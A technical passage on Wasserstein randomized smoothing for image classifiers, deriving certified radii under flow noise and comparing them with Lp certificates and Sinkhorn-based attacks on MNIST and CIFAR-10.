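They attribute this to the noise largely cancelling over larger areas. The total mass in a square of k × k pixels changes only through the 4k flows that cross its border, because any flow inside the square subtracts from one of its pixels and adds to another. The variance of this total is therefore 4kσ², compared with k²σ² for independent noise of variance σ² on every pixel. For a 10 × 10 square, the standard deviation is 6.3σ with flow noise and 10σ with independent noise. Flow noise changes the total less than independent noise when k > 4 and more when k < 4.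 It suits a classifier that relies on how much of the digit lies in each part of the image, but it is worse for one that needs fine detail.

### Negative pixels and the valid range

The noise makes a black pixel negative about half the time, so nearly every noisy copy of a digit contains negative pixels. The proof still holds because it defines the base classifier on arbitrary arrays.

The limit on valid pixel values only restricts the attacker, so the certificate still holds, but a certificate that used the limit could be larger. For ordinary L1 attacks on pixels, *Improved l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) derives formulas that use the range from 0 to 1 and obtains significantly better certified robustness. These formulas don't carry over directly to flows, because the range limits each pixel separately, whereas in the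 flow domain the same limit applies to a sum of up to four flows.

The certificate still holds if the defender sets negative pixels in the noisy copies to zero before classifying them, because this step becomes part of the base classifier. Khilji and colleagues likewise note that a projection applied after Gaussian noise leaves the usual certificate valid.

Discarding invalid copies is riskier, since they show that a vote among the surviving copies can give a false radius. They also prove that the usual Gaussian certificate still holds if the set of surviving inputs is convex. The flow plans that produce valid images form a convex set, because any average of two valid images is valid.

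With Laplace noise, Levine and Feizi's condition holds under any fixed filter, convex or not, because it depends only on the ratio between two classes. Suppose a filter keeps one in ten noisy copies, and 90% of those kept have the winning label. Then 9% of all copies are kept with the winning label, and 1% are kept with another label. If an attack changes each share by a factor of at most 3, the winning share is still at least 3% and the other share is at most 3%, so the guarantee ends at the same distance as without a filter. This argument is a deduction from the Laplace inequality, and it has little practical value because a filter for valid images would discard almost every noisy copy.

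### Color images

The attacker is not allowed to move mass between color channels, so the Wasserstein distance between the original and attacked images is the sum of the distances in red, green and blue. The L1 norm of the combined list of flows from all three channels is also the sum of the three channels' norms. The lemma therefore holds for the combined list, and the theorem applies unchanged when every flow in every channel receives independent noise.

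This gives the attacker a single budget to divide among the channels. Separate certificates for each channel would be weaker, because a proof that red changes are safe and another that green changes are safe do not cover an attacker who makes both. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an attacker can change both an image and its accompanying text, separate guarantees for the two do not combine in general, and a joint certificate needs its own analysis. Color channels avoid this problem because all the flows have the same kind of noise and count toward the same norm.

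### A worked example and the sampling ceiling

Levine and Feizi's largest median certified radius on MNIST is 0.0132, at σ = 0.01. They don't report the votes behind it, but they can be calculated from the formula. Since 4ρ/σ is 5.28 and exp(5.28) is about 196, the winning class must be at least 196 times as likely as all the others together, which means p ≥ 196/197, or about 0.995.

The p in the formula is again a lower confidence bound. Levine and Feizi use 1,000 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 10,000 new ones to compute the bound at 95% confidence. To reach a bound of 0.995, the classifier must give the winning label to about 9,960 of the 10,000 copies.

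Even a unanimous vote proves only so much. If the true probability were p, the chance of 10,000 votes out of 10,000 would be p to the power 10,000. This chance reaches 5% at p = 0.9997, which is therefore the highest possible bound. The corresponding radius is

(0.01/4) · ln(0.9997/0.0003) ≈ 0.0203.

No image can get a larger certificate at this noise level, however stable its classification. The ceiling is about 2.03σ for any σ, and it rises only with the logarithm of the number of copies. Ten times as many copies would add 0.58σ, raising the ceiling at σ = 0.01 from 0.020 to 0.026. With the original number of copies, the stricter 99.9% confidence level that Cohen and colleagues used would lower the ceiling to 0.018.

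The ceiling explains two of Levine and Feizi's results. At σ = 0.005 it is 0.0101, exactly the median they report for MNIST at that noise level. A single dissenting vote would have reduced the radius to 0.0096, so at least half the test images must have received unanimous votes. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.00005, the ceiling and the reported median are both 0.000101. In both cases, the number of samples limited the median radius, not the noise level. If the votes on MNIST had stayed unanimous over 100,000 copies, the median at σ = 0.005 would have been 0.0130, almost the same as the best median.

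### A tighter bound for the same noise

Levine and Feizi's condition assumes that the winning class's probability falls as far as possible while the other classes' probabilities rise as far as possible. Both can't happen at once, because the probabilities must sum to 1. In the example with p = 0.9, a factor of 3 would leave the winning class with 0.3 and the other classes with a combined 0.3. But if the other classes have only 0.3, the winning class must have 0.7.

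It is enough to bound the rivals. Their total probability starts at 1 − p and grows by a factor of at most exp(ρ/b), so the winner keeps its majority as long as

exp(ρ/b) · (1 − p) ≤ 1/2.

With p = 0.9, the factor can now be 5 instead of 3. Solving for ρ gives an L1 radius of −b · ln(2(1 − p)). *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) lists this formula and credits it to Teng, Lee and Yuan (2019). *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives an equivalent bound using a different method. Under that bound, the winner's probability at distance r is at least 1 − exp(r/b) · (1 − p), as long as this value is at least one half.

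Applied to flows and converted to L2 ground distance, the radius becomes

ρ = (σ/2) · ln(1/(2(1 − p))).

At σ = 0.01 and p = 0.995 this is 0.005 · ln(100), or about 0.023, compared with 0.0132 from the original condition. The sampling ceiling rises from 0.020 to 0.037. These figures are calculated from the two formulas and were not reported by Levine and Feizi. The improvement needs no new training or samples, because the same votes go into a different formula. The tighter bound is never smaller than the original. The difference vanishes as p approaches one half, and the tighter bound approaches twice the original as p approaches 1. However, it loses the protection against filtering, because it relies on the probabilities of all copies summing to 1.

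The larger radius from the tighter bound does not always mean many more certified images. For L1 attacks on CIFAR-10 pixels, Lin and colleagues report certified accuracies of 60.4% with the tighter bound and 55.7% with the older one at radius 0.5, and 38.8% and 33.2% at radius 1.0. At radius 2.0, the older bound is slightly ahead, at 17.0% to 16.3%. This cannot happen when both bounds are computed from the same votes, so the two sets of results probably come from different training or sampling runs.

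For noise on pixels, Yang and colleagues prove that the tighter radius is the largest one that p alone can guarantee. The classifier that attains this limit compares a single coordinate with a threshold. For a two-dimensional image, no image classifier can do this with a single flow, because many different noise draws produce the same noisy image. A larger Wasserstein radius may therefore be provable, but proving it would require working with the distribution of the noise in pixels, which is far more complicated than a product of Laplace densities.

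### Uniform and Gaussian noise

The proof requires only that the noise is added to the flows and comes with a guarantee for shifts of limited L1 norm. Any other noise with both properties also gives a Wasserstein certificate.

Uniform noise between −λ and λ on every flow is a possible alternative to Laplace noise. Its L1 radius is 2λ · (p − 1/2), and its standard deviation is λ/√3. On pixels, at L1 radius 1.0, Yang and colleagues certified 59% of CIFAR-10 images with uniform noise and 39% with Laplace noise using the tighter bound. On ImageNet, the figures were 49% and 40%.

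This advantage may not carry over to flows. Yang and colleagues attribute much of it to training, because their networks learned to classify images with uniform noise more accurately than images with Laplace noise of the same strength. When they rotated the noise, so that each pixel received a mixture of many independent draws, the difference in training accuracy disappeared. Flow noise also mixes draws, since each interior pixel receives the sum of four. The sum of four uniform draws is distributed much like a bell curve, and the sum of four Laplace draws is closer to one than a single draw is. The base classifier would therefore receive fairly similar noise in both cases.

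Gaussian noise works because the L2 norm of a flow plan never exceeds its L1 norm. An attacked image within Wasserstein distance ρ of the original has a representation within L1 distance ρ of the original's, and therefore within L2 distance ρ. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee for L2 shifts then gives a Wasserstein radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With Gaussian noise, we also don't have to divide by √2 for L2 ground distance, which was necessary because of diagonal moves. If 0.1 of the mass moves one step diagonally, half by each of the two routes, the move uses four flows of 0.05. Their L1 norm is 0.2, but their L2 norm is 0.1, which is less than the move's L2 ground cost of 0.141. We can split any longer move into diagonal and straight steps. Each step adds at most the moved mass to the L2 norm, and the number of steps is never more than the straight-line distance. So every image within W1 distance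 ρ, measured with L2 ground distance, has a representation within L2 distance ρ in the flow domain.

The table gives the resulting radii for L2 ground distance at σ = 0.01. They are all calculated from the formulas.

| Noise on the flows | Radius | p = 0.9 | p = 0.995 | p = 0.9997 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laplace, original condition | (σ/4) · ln(p/(1 − p)) | 0.0055 | 0.0132 | 0.0203 |
| Laplace, tighter bound | (σ/2) · ln(1/(2(1 − p))) | 0.0080 | 0.0230 | 0.0371 |
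| Uniform | √6 · σ · (p − 1/2) | 0.0098 | 0.0121 | 0.0122 |
| Gaussian | σ · Φ⁻¹(p) | 0.0128 | 0.0258 | 0.0343 |

Uniform noise gives a larger radius than either Laplace formula at p = 0.9, but its certified radius cannot exceed 1.22σ, even with a perfect vote. Gaussian noise gives the largest radius at p = 0.995, and Laplace noise with the tighter bound does so when the vote is nearly unanimous. The comparison assumes that each kind of noise leads to the same votes, which only an experiment could confirm, and Levine and Feizi tested only Laplace noise on flows.

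### Why deterministic smoothing fails on two-dimensional flows

*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) later introduced a method for L1 attacks that has no sampling error. For a pixel value between 0 and 1, the method draws a random threshold and replaces the value with the center of the interval in which it falls, instead of adding noise to it. A value of 0.3 becomes 0.25 if the threshold is 0.5, because it lies between 0 and 0.5. It becomes 0.6 if the threshold is 0.2, because it then lies between 0.2 and 1.

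Values of 0.3 and 0.4 differ after this step only if the threshold falls between them. If thresholds are drawn uniformly from 0 to 2λ, where λ is at least 0.5, this happens with probability 0.1/(2λ). Summing over all pixels shows that an attack of L1 size ρ changes the noisy image with probability at most ρ/(2λ), so no class's probability can change by more than that.

This sum is a valid bound even if the thresholds depend on one another. The method can therefore draw one random number and derive every pixel's threshold from it by a fixed offset. Because pixel values have only 256 levels, only a limited number of draws give different results, and the method can try them all. At the highest noise level tested on CIFAR-10, this takes about 3,100 runs of the network instead of 100,000, which reduced the time per image from 13.44 seconds to 0.41. At L1 radius 4.0, the method certified 36% of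 the images, compared with 27% for uniform noise.

Added noise does not allow the same shortcut. In an example from the 2021 paper, two pixels receive the same uniform draw between −0.5 and 0.5, and the classifier checks whether the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. The shared noise cancels in the comparison, so the classifier always outputs yes at (0.8, 0.2) and no at (0.6, 0.4). These points are 0.4 apart in L1 distance, so independent noise would have limited the change in the vote to 40 percentage points. In Wasserstein smoothing, too, the noise must be independent across flows, although the resulting pixel noise is not independent.

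Replacing the added noise with thresholds breaks the Wasserstein proof at its third step. Thresholds apply to flow values, so two plans that differ by a loop produce the same image before thresholding but generally different images after it. The defender would therefore need a fixed rule for choosing one plan per image. The L1 guarantee covers the attacked image's closest representation, but the rule may choose one far away.

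A defender could make the plan unique by allowing flows only along certain routes. On an MNIST digit, for example, mass could move freely within each row but change rows only in the 14th column. Every image would then have exactly one plan, as in a single row of pixels. But to move down one pixel in the last column, mass would have to travel 14 steps left, one down and 14 right. An attack with a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 could therefore change the flows by 0.29, so the certified radius would shrink by a factor of 29.

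One-dimensional data do not have this problem. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* applies noise-based Wasserstein smoothing to time series. Each normalized series has exactly one flow plan from a given reference, and if the reference has all its mass at the first position, every flow is between 0 and 1, as the thresholds require. Deterministic smoothing should therefore work for such data without reducing the radius.

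## The certified radii and their comparison with Lp certificates

Levine and Feizi tested Wasserstein smoothing on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the network architectures that Wong and colleagues used. They trained the base classifiers on noisy images, drawing new noise for each batch and adding the same draw to every image in it to save computation. At test time the smoothed classifier takes a vote over 10,000 noisy copies of each image, and the certificates hold at 95% confidence.

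The confidence level makes little difference to the radii. At the stricter 99.9% level used by Cohen and colleagues, the best MNIST median would fall from 0.0132 to about 0.0127. All the Wasserstein radii below use L2 ground distance.

### Results on MNIST

The largest median certified radius on MNIST is 0.0132, at σ = 0.01, where the smoothed classifier labels 97.98% of the digits correctly. The table also gives results for the baseline, which adds Laplace noise with the same σ to each pixel and converts its L1 certificate to a Wasserstein certificate using the inequality L1 ≤ 2 · W1. "Base accuracy" is the accuracy of the base classifier on single noisy images.

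| σ | Flow noise: accuracy | Flow noise: base accuracy | Flow noise: median radius | Pixel noise: accuracy | Pixel noise: base accuracy | Pixel noise: median radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 98.71% | 97.94% | 0.0101 | 98.87% | 97.47% | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 97.98% | 94.95% | 0.0132 | 97.44% | 89.32% | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 93.99% | 79.72% | 0.0095 | 91.11% | 67.08% | 0.0030 |
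| 0.05 | 74.22% | 43.67% | 0 | 61.44% | 33.80% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 49.41% | 30.26% | 0 | 34.92% | 25.56% | none |

The radius is σ/4 times the logarithm of the odds that a noisy copy gets the winning label, so increasing σ enlarges the radius only if the logarithm shrinks by a smaller factor. When σ doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, the odds behind the median radius drop from 196:1 to about 7:1. Their logarithm falls by more than half, from 5.3 to 1.9, so the radius shrinks. At σ = 0.005, the number of samples limits the radius.

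At σ = 0.05, the flow-noise classifier is right on 74% of the digits, but its median radius is zero. This is probably because a class can win with less than half the votes, while a certificate requires more than half. The base classifier labels only 44% of the noisy digits correctly at this noise level.

### Why the gain over pixel noise exceeds √2

At equal votes and equal σ, flow noise would give a radius √2 (about 1.41) times the baseline's. The measured medians differ by a factor of 1.6 at σ = 0.005, 2.5 at σ = 0.01 and 3.2 at σ = 0.02.

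Comparing two kinds of noise at the same σ can be misleading. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) gives an example with L1 certificates. At σ = 0.25, Gaussian noise certifies about 40% of images at radius 0.5 and uniform noise certifies none, but uniform noise does better when both classifiers have the same accuracy on ordinary images. A fairer comparison here uses the best σ for each method, which gives medians of 0.0132 and 0.0062, a factor of 2.1, with accuracies of 97.98% and 98.87%.

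The baseline did best at the smallest σ tested, so a smaller σ might have improved its result slightly. With 10,000 samples, its certified radius can't exceed about 1.43σ, which is 0.0072 at σ = 0.005 and lower for smaller σ. The radius for flow noise would still be at least 1.8 times as large.

The rest of the gain comes from the winning class receiving a larger share of the votes under flow noise. At σ = 0.01, the median radii imply a winning probability of about 0.995 with flow noise and 0.953 with pixel noise. The log odds are 5.3 and 3.0, a ratio of 1.76, and multiplying by √2 gives the measured factor of 2.5.

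Levine and Feizi explain the better votes with their patch argument, which is that flow noise changes the total brightness of a square less than pixel noise does once the square is more than four pixels wide.

The difference is even larger for patches that touch the border of the image, because no mass crosses the border. Only 28 flows connect the top half of an MNIST digit to the bottom half, so flow noise changes the total in the top half with a standard deviation of √28 · σ, or 5.3σ. Pixel noise adds an independent draw to each of the 392 pixels in the top half, which gives a standard deviation of 19.8σ. At σ = 0.01, these are 5% and 20% of the digit's total brightness. Flow noise would therefore interfere much less with a classifier that separates a 7 from an L by the position of the long horizontal stroke.

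The same point can be put in terms of waves of light and dark running across the image. For a wave that repeats every L pixels, the variance of the noise relative to pixel noise is

2 − 2 · cos(2π/L).

This is 0.2 for a wavelength of 14 pixels, 1 for a wavelength of six, and 4 for alternating columns. Flow noise therefore falls mostly on fine detail.

The base accuracies fit this explanation, since accuracy is almost 13 percentage points higher with flow noise at σ = 0.02. But Levine and Feizi offer the patch argument only as a plausible intuition, and they did not test which features their networks rely on.

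The baseline's smaller radius is partly offset by the fact that an L1 certificate doesn't depend on how far brightness moves. Its median radius of 0.0062 covers an attacker moving 0.62% of the mass anywhere in the image, while the flow certificate covers moving 1.32% by one pixel or 0.13% by ten. For moves longer than about two pixels, the baseline tolerates more mass.

### CIFAR-10 and the radii in pixel units

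The certified radii are much smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The best median radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.000223, about one sixtieth of the MNIST figure. It occurs at σ = 0.0002, where accuracy is 77.57%.

Most of the gap comes from dividing each image by its total brightness. An average MNIST digit has a total of about 102.5, counting a white pixel as 1. An average CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 color values with a mean of about 0.47, for a total near 1,450. Multiplying a radius by the total turns it back into pixel units:

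- On MNIST, 0.0132 × 102.5 ≈ 1.35, so an attacker can move the brightness of 1.35 white pixels by one pixel.
- On CIFAR-10, 0.000223 × 1,450 ≈ 0.32, so an attacker can move about a third of the full intensity of one color value by one pixel, or 82 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

In these units, the gap is a factor of about four. The figures are approximate because images differ in total brightness, and the image with the median radius may not have average brightness.

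| σ on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Base accuracy | Median radius | In pixel units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00005 | 87.01% | 86.02% | 0.000101 | 0.15 |
| 0.0001 | 83.39% | 82.08% | 0.000179 | 0.26 |
| 0.0002 | 77.57% | 75.46% | 0.000223 | 0.32 |
| 0.0005 | 68.75% | 65.12% | 0.000209 | 0.30 |
| 0.001 | 61.65% | 57.03% | 0.000127 | 0.18 |

The noise is also strong, even though the values of σ are small. At σ = 0.0002, each flow has a standard deviation of 0.29 in pixel units, so the noise on each color value away from the border has a standard deviation of about 0.58, more than half the range from black to full intensity.

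Smoothing reduces accuracy far more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Ordinary networks label about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and smoothing at the noise level with the best median radius lowers this by about 17 points, compared with about one point on MNIST. Raising σ from 0.0001 to 0.0002 increases the radius by a quarter but lowers accuracy by almost six points.

Levine and Feizi did not report the pixel-noise baseline on CIFAR-10. Later work on L1 certificates gives a rough substitute.

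### Do newer L1 certificates give larger Wasserstein radii?

L1 certificates usually apply to pixel values between 0 and 1, without normalization. If a classifier has a certified L1 radius R on an image with total brightness S, the L1 radius in the normalized image is R/S. The inequality L1 ≤ 2 · W1 then gives a Wasserstein radius of

ρ = R / (2S).

The inequality holds for either ground distance, so the conversion needs no factor of √2. The attacked image must have the same total brightness as the original, as in the repaired definition by Hu and colleagues.

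For an average CIFAR-10 photograph, 0.000223 corresponds to an L1 radius of 0.000223 × 2,900, or about 0.65. Several methods now certify more than half the test images at much larger L1 radii. The table converts three results for an image of average brightness and for an entirely white image, which has the highest possible total brightness, 3,072.

| Noise on CIFAR-10 pixels | Certified accuracy | L1 radius | W1 radius, average image | W1 radius, white image |
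| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laplace, tighter bound | 61% | 0.5 | 0.00017 | 0.00008 |
| Uniform | 51% | 1.5 | 0.00052 | 0.00024 |
| Deterministic thresholds | 51.3% | 2.0 | 0.00069 | 0.00033 |

The first two rows come from Yang and colleagues, and the third comes from the deterministic method that Levine and Feizi published in 2021. For the average image, the deterministic method certifies a radius about three times that of Wasserstein smoothing.

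The last column shows that the result doesn't depend on average brightness. No CIFAR-10 image has a total pixel intensity above 3,072, so any image with a certified L1 radius of 2.0 has a certified Wasserstein radius of at least 0.00033. More than half the test images have that L1 radius, so the median Wasserstein radius exceeds 0.000223 however bright the individual images are. The median for uniform noise also exceeds 0.000223 under this bound, but only slightly.

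These classifiers are less accurate on ordinary images. The one in the third row gets 68% right, compared with 77.57% for Wasserstein smoothing. But a version with less noise gets 77.85% right and certifies 63% of the images at L1 radius 1.0. For an average photograph, that L1 radius corresponds to a Wasserstein radius of 0.00034. So at nearly equal accuracy, the L1 method certifies more images at a larger radius. Its guarantee is also broader, because it covers moving the same amount of brightness any distance.

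This is a rough calculation, and it doesn't show that pixel noise is better than flow noise. The experiments differ in several ways:

- The L1 papers used other network architectures and training procedures, and some of the best results from Yang and colleagues use extra training data, though the one in the table does not.
- Yang and colleagues drew 100,000 samples per image, ten times as many as Wasserstein smoothing, and the deterministic method has no sampling error.
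- The deterministic certificate covers only valid images with the usual 256 brightness levels, whereas the flow certificate also covers arrays with negative pixels.
- With the tighter Laplace bound, the votes behind Levine and Feizi's 2019 median on CIFAR-10 would give about 0.00038.

The tighter bound alone thus closes a good part of the gap. The fairest available comparison is with pixel noise under the older bound. Interpolating between the certified accuracies that Lin and colleagues list for it gives a median L1 radius of about 0.63, or 0.00022 after conversion, which is almost exactly the figure for flow noise. On MNIST, by contrast, flow noise more than doubled the radius. Better networks and more samples may have made up the difference on CIFAR-10, or flow noise may help less on photographs, where fine texture matters more. Testing both kinds of noise on the same network would show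 which explanation is right.

For MNIST, an L1 method would need a median radius of about 2.7 to match 0.0132 on an average digit.

### Two recent sets of larger L1 figures

Lin and colleagues report much higher numbers in 2026. Their analytic approximation gives certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 76.1% for Laplace noise and 81.0% for uniform noise at an L1 radius of 3.0. That radius would convert to a Wasserstein radius of about 0.001, more than four times the 2019 median.

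These figures carry a weaker guarantee than the ones above. The method runs the network once, approximates its response to noise as linear, and samples from a distribution fitted to that approximation. The confidence bound accounts for sampling error but not for error in the approximation. The mathematical analysis covers only Gaussian noise, and Lin and colleagues leave other kinds to future work.

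Lin and colleagues' own comparison suggests that the error is large. The approximation runs on networks trained without noise. On such networks, ordinary sampling certified between 10% and 13% of the CIFAR-10 images at L1 radius 0.5, while the approximation certified at least 84%. An accurate approximation of the noisy vote should roughly agree with a direct count of it. The larger figures are therefore unlikely to be guarantees about the vote, which makes them a poor basis for a Wasserstein certificate.

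Noise that adapts to the image has a different problem. In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) give each pixel its own noise level and report up to 182.6% higher certified accuracy at large radii. In the most flexible version, a small network chooses the noise levels for each image. Hong and colleagues point out that earlier methods of this kind could lose their guarantee, because an attacked image would get different noise from the original. Their proof avoids this by using the noise levels chosen for the clean image on the attacked image too. But a deployed classifier receives only the attacked image and can't determine the clean image's levels. Their versions with a single noise pattern for the whole dataset don't have this problem.

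Hong and colleagues measure the certified region by its volume as well as its radius. If there are two pixels and the noise is four times as strong on one as on the other, the weaker noise limits the radius, and the volume-based figure is twice the radius. They acknowledge that this figure is not a formal guarantee. Only the radius can be used in the conversion to Wasserstein distance.

### What L2 and L-infinity certificates imply

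A certified radius is defined only relative to a distance. The definition in *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice of distance open, so the same classifier can have very different radii on the same image, depending on the distance chosen.

L2 and L-infinity certificates also imply Wasserstein certificates. As in the proof of the L1 inequality, the total mass M that moves is at most W1. The losses of all pixels add up to at most M, so their squares add up to at most M², and the same is true of the gains. Hence

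L2 ≤ √2 · W1 and L-infinity ≤ W1

for normalized images. An L2 radius R on the original image gives a Wasserstein radius of R/(√2 · S), and an L-infinity radius R gives R/S.

Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise shows how little the bare numbers mean. In the example from the first section, with σ = 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.897 on the winning class's probability, the L2 radius is 0.63. The formulas that Hong and colleagues collect give the same radius for L1, and they divide it by the square root of the number of values for L-infinity. On an average CIFAR-10 photograph, the same votes certify these radii:

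| Distance | Certified radius |
| --- | --- |
| L1 | 0.63 |
| L2 | 0.63 |
| L-infinity | 0.011 |
| W1 | 0.00031 |

All four guarantees are for the same classifier, image and set of votes. The L2 guarantee is the strongest and implies the other three. It is stronger than the L1 guarantee even though their radii are equal, because an L2 ball contains every change in the L1 ball of the same radius and many more.

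A certificate's usefulness depends on the changes an attacker might make. The next table gives measurements of three changes to an average CIFAR-10 photograph. For scale, 0.3 is a little under a third of the full intensity of one color value.

| Change | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | W1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move 0.3 by one pixel | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.3 | 0.00021 |
| Move 0.3 by 20 pixels | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.3 | 0.0041 |
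| Darken every value by one step of 255 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.004 | not permitted |

Wasserstein smoothing's median radius of 0.000223 covers only the first change. An L1 radius of 2.0 covers only the two moves, an L-infinity radius of 2/255 covers only the faint darkening, and an L2 radius of 0.435 covers all three changes.

Researchers have certified that last radius for many images as a by-product of work on L-infinity attacks. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) explains that smoothing methods certify an L-infinity radius ε by proving an L2 radius of ε · √d, where d is the number of values in the image. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so an L-infinity radius of 2/255 requires an L2 radius of 0.435. The best result in that paper's survey certifies 62.6% of the images at this radius, with 78.8% accuracy on unperturbed images. For an average photograph, this L2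 radius converts to a Wasserstein radius of 0.00021. Wasserstein smoothing certifies about half the images at nearly the same radius, with slightly lower accuracy. At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the required L2 radius rises to 1.74 and certified accuracy drops to 25.2%.

L-infinity certificates alone imply only small Wasserstein radii. A certificate for 8/255, a standard budget for L-infinity attacks, implies a Wasserstein radius of only 0.00002 on the average photograph, about a tenth of the radius that Wasserstein smoothing certifies. The implied radius is small because an attacker who can move brightness between pixels needs to change only a few of them, but can change those a lot.

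Conversions in the other direction, from Wasserstein to Lp, are even weaker. A small L1 change can move brightness from one corner to the opposite one, almost 44 pixels away on a 32 × 32 image. A Wasserstein radius of 0.000223 therefore guarantees an L1 radius of only about 0.015, or fewer than four brightness steps summed over the image, and only if the total in each color channel stays the same. A Wasserstein certificate guarantees almost no protection against ordinary Lp attacks, although an L1 or L2 certificate of useful size does protect against small Wasserstein attacks.

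Image size also affects the comparison. Yang and colleagues prove that smoothing methods that use only the vote can't certify L1 or L2 radii that grow with the number of pixels while keeping the classifier useful. Their L1 results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are similar in size, and their best training method certifies 51% of ImageNet images at radius 1.5. But an ImageNet photograph has 150,528 color values, which total about 75,000 at half brightness. An L1 radius of 1.5 therefore gives only 0.00001 on such a photograph, compared with 0.00052 on an average CIFAR-10 image, although in both cases the attacker may move three quarters of one color value's full intensity.

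## The gap between certified radii and successful attacks

Levine and Feizi also attacked their smoothed classifiers. On MNIST, the median radius that the classifier withstood was about a hundred times the median certified radius. The smallest perturbation that would change the classification lies somewhere between the two, because the attack can miss smaller adversarial perturbations and the certificate is conservative.

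### How the attack worked

Levine and Feizi used the projected Sinkhorn attack with the settings of Wong and colleagues. The attack follows the gradient of the loss, but a vote has no useful gradient because each noisy copy of the image contributes only a class label, and a tiny change to the image usually alters none of the labels. They therefore adapted a technique that Hadi Salman and colleagues had published earlier in 2019, in which the attacker replaces each label with the network's softmax output and averages these outputs over 128 noisy copies. The softmax output gives every class a share between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with the image.

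Suppose a classifier assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to the correct class on three noisy copies of an image. All three are above one half, so the vote is three to zero for the correct class. If a small step by the attacker lowers the last probability to 0.54, the vote doesn't change, but the average falls from 0.77 to 0.75, so the attacker can tell that the step helped.

On MNIST, the attack starts with a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.3 and enlarges it by 10% every ten steps, for up to 200 steps. On CIFAR-10, it starts at 0.001 and enlarges the ball by 17% at a time, for up to 400 steps. After every step, the smoothed classifier takes a vote over 10,000 noisy copies of the image. The attack ends when the vote gives a wrong class or is so close that the classifier abstains, and Levine and Feizi record the ball's radius. Attacking one image can take two million runs of the base classifier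 on MNIST and four million on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, they attacked a random sample of 1,000 images.

This procedure can make the classifier look less robust than it is. It counts abstention as failure and stops at the first failure, so a classifier that votes again with new noise after every step gets many chances to fail by bad luck. Suppose that, in the long run, the classifier would assign 52% of noisy copies to the correct class and the rest to one other class. With 10,000 copies per vote and 95% confidence, it abstains if the correct class gets fewer than about 5,100 of them. That happens in about 2% of votes, but the chance of at least one abstention in ten votes is about one in five. At 54% the chance is negligible, so the effect matters only for images that the attacker has almost succeeded in getting misclassified. One more vote with fresh noise on the final image would remove most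 of the bias.

For this reason Levine and Feizi call their results a lower bound on the true accuracy under attack. The bound is right for this attack, but a stronger one could still push accuracy lower.

### Accuracy under attack

Levine and Feizi attacked the classifiers with the largest median certified radii, which used σ = 0.01 on MNIST and σ = 0.0002 on CIFAR-10. On both datasets the smoothed classifier resisted attack significantly better than an ordinary network. On MNIST it also did better at every radius than two other defenses that Wong and colleagues had tested: rounding every pixel to black or white, and a network with provable L-infinity robustness.

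On MNIST, the smoothed classifier was more accurate than the adversarially trained network under small attacks and less accurate under large ones. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was more accurate under attack, though it also started about three percentage points ahead on unaltered images.

Even the small attacks are large compared with the certified radii. The first ball has a radius 23 times the median certified radius on MNIST and 4.5 times on CIFAR-10, so the experiment did not test any classifier near its certified radius.

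Later work casts doubt on the MNIST ranking at large radii. The adversarial training had used projected Sinkhorn, the same attack that Levine and Feizi used for the comparison. With exact projection, Wu and colleagues reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 1.1% at radius 0.1, so its lead over smoothing at radii above 0.3 may not be real. The CIFAR-10 network resisted the stronger attacks better, with 72.4% accuracy at radius 0.001, but the smoothed classifier's accuracy at that radius is unknown.

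### What the factor of one hundred measures

A hundred times 0.0132 is about 1.3, enough to move all of a digit's brightness by more than one pixel. But 1.3 is the radius of the ball the attack was searching when it succeeded, so the altered image may be much closer to the original.

Projected Sinkhorn tends to leave most of its budget unused. In Wu and colleagues' measurements on MNIST, it used 22% on average. If the same share applied to the smoothed classifier, the altered digits would be about 0.3 from the originals and the factor would fall from 100 to about 22. This is a rough estimate, because Wu and colleagues used a fixed ball and did not attack a smoothed classifier. Anyone with the altered images from the original experiment could replace the estimate with a measurement by computing each image's exact Wasserstein distance from its original, without rerunning the attack.

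A repeat of the experiment should also start with smaller balls. With a first ball of 0.3, even an attack that fooled the classifier on every digit at the first step would appear to leave a gap of 23.

### Where ordinary networks fail

The stronger attacks of 2020 better show how large the certified radii are in practice. The table compares these radii with Wu and colleagues' results for ordinary networks. The last row is interpolated from the accuracies they report.

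| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median certified radius, smoothed classifier | 0.0132 | 0.000223 |
| Radius of the attacks in the next two rows | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Ordinary network's accuracy, projected Sinkhorn | 96.5% | 93.0% |
| Ordinary network's accuracy, exact projection | 63.4% | 30.3% |
| Radius at which exact projection lowers accuracy to 50% | about 0.13 | about 0.0007 |

Attacks thus make an ordinary network misclassify half the test images at about ten times the median certified radius on MNIST and about three times on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues obtained a similar figure for MNIST with a different attack, which needed an average radius of 0.135 to fool an ordinary network, compared with 0.443 for the original attack.

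The MNIST comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the certificate also covers images with pixels brighter than white. If such images are allowed, an attack with exact projection lowers the ordinary network's accuracy to 50% at a radius of about 0.09, or seven times the median certified radius.

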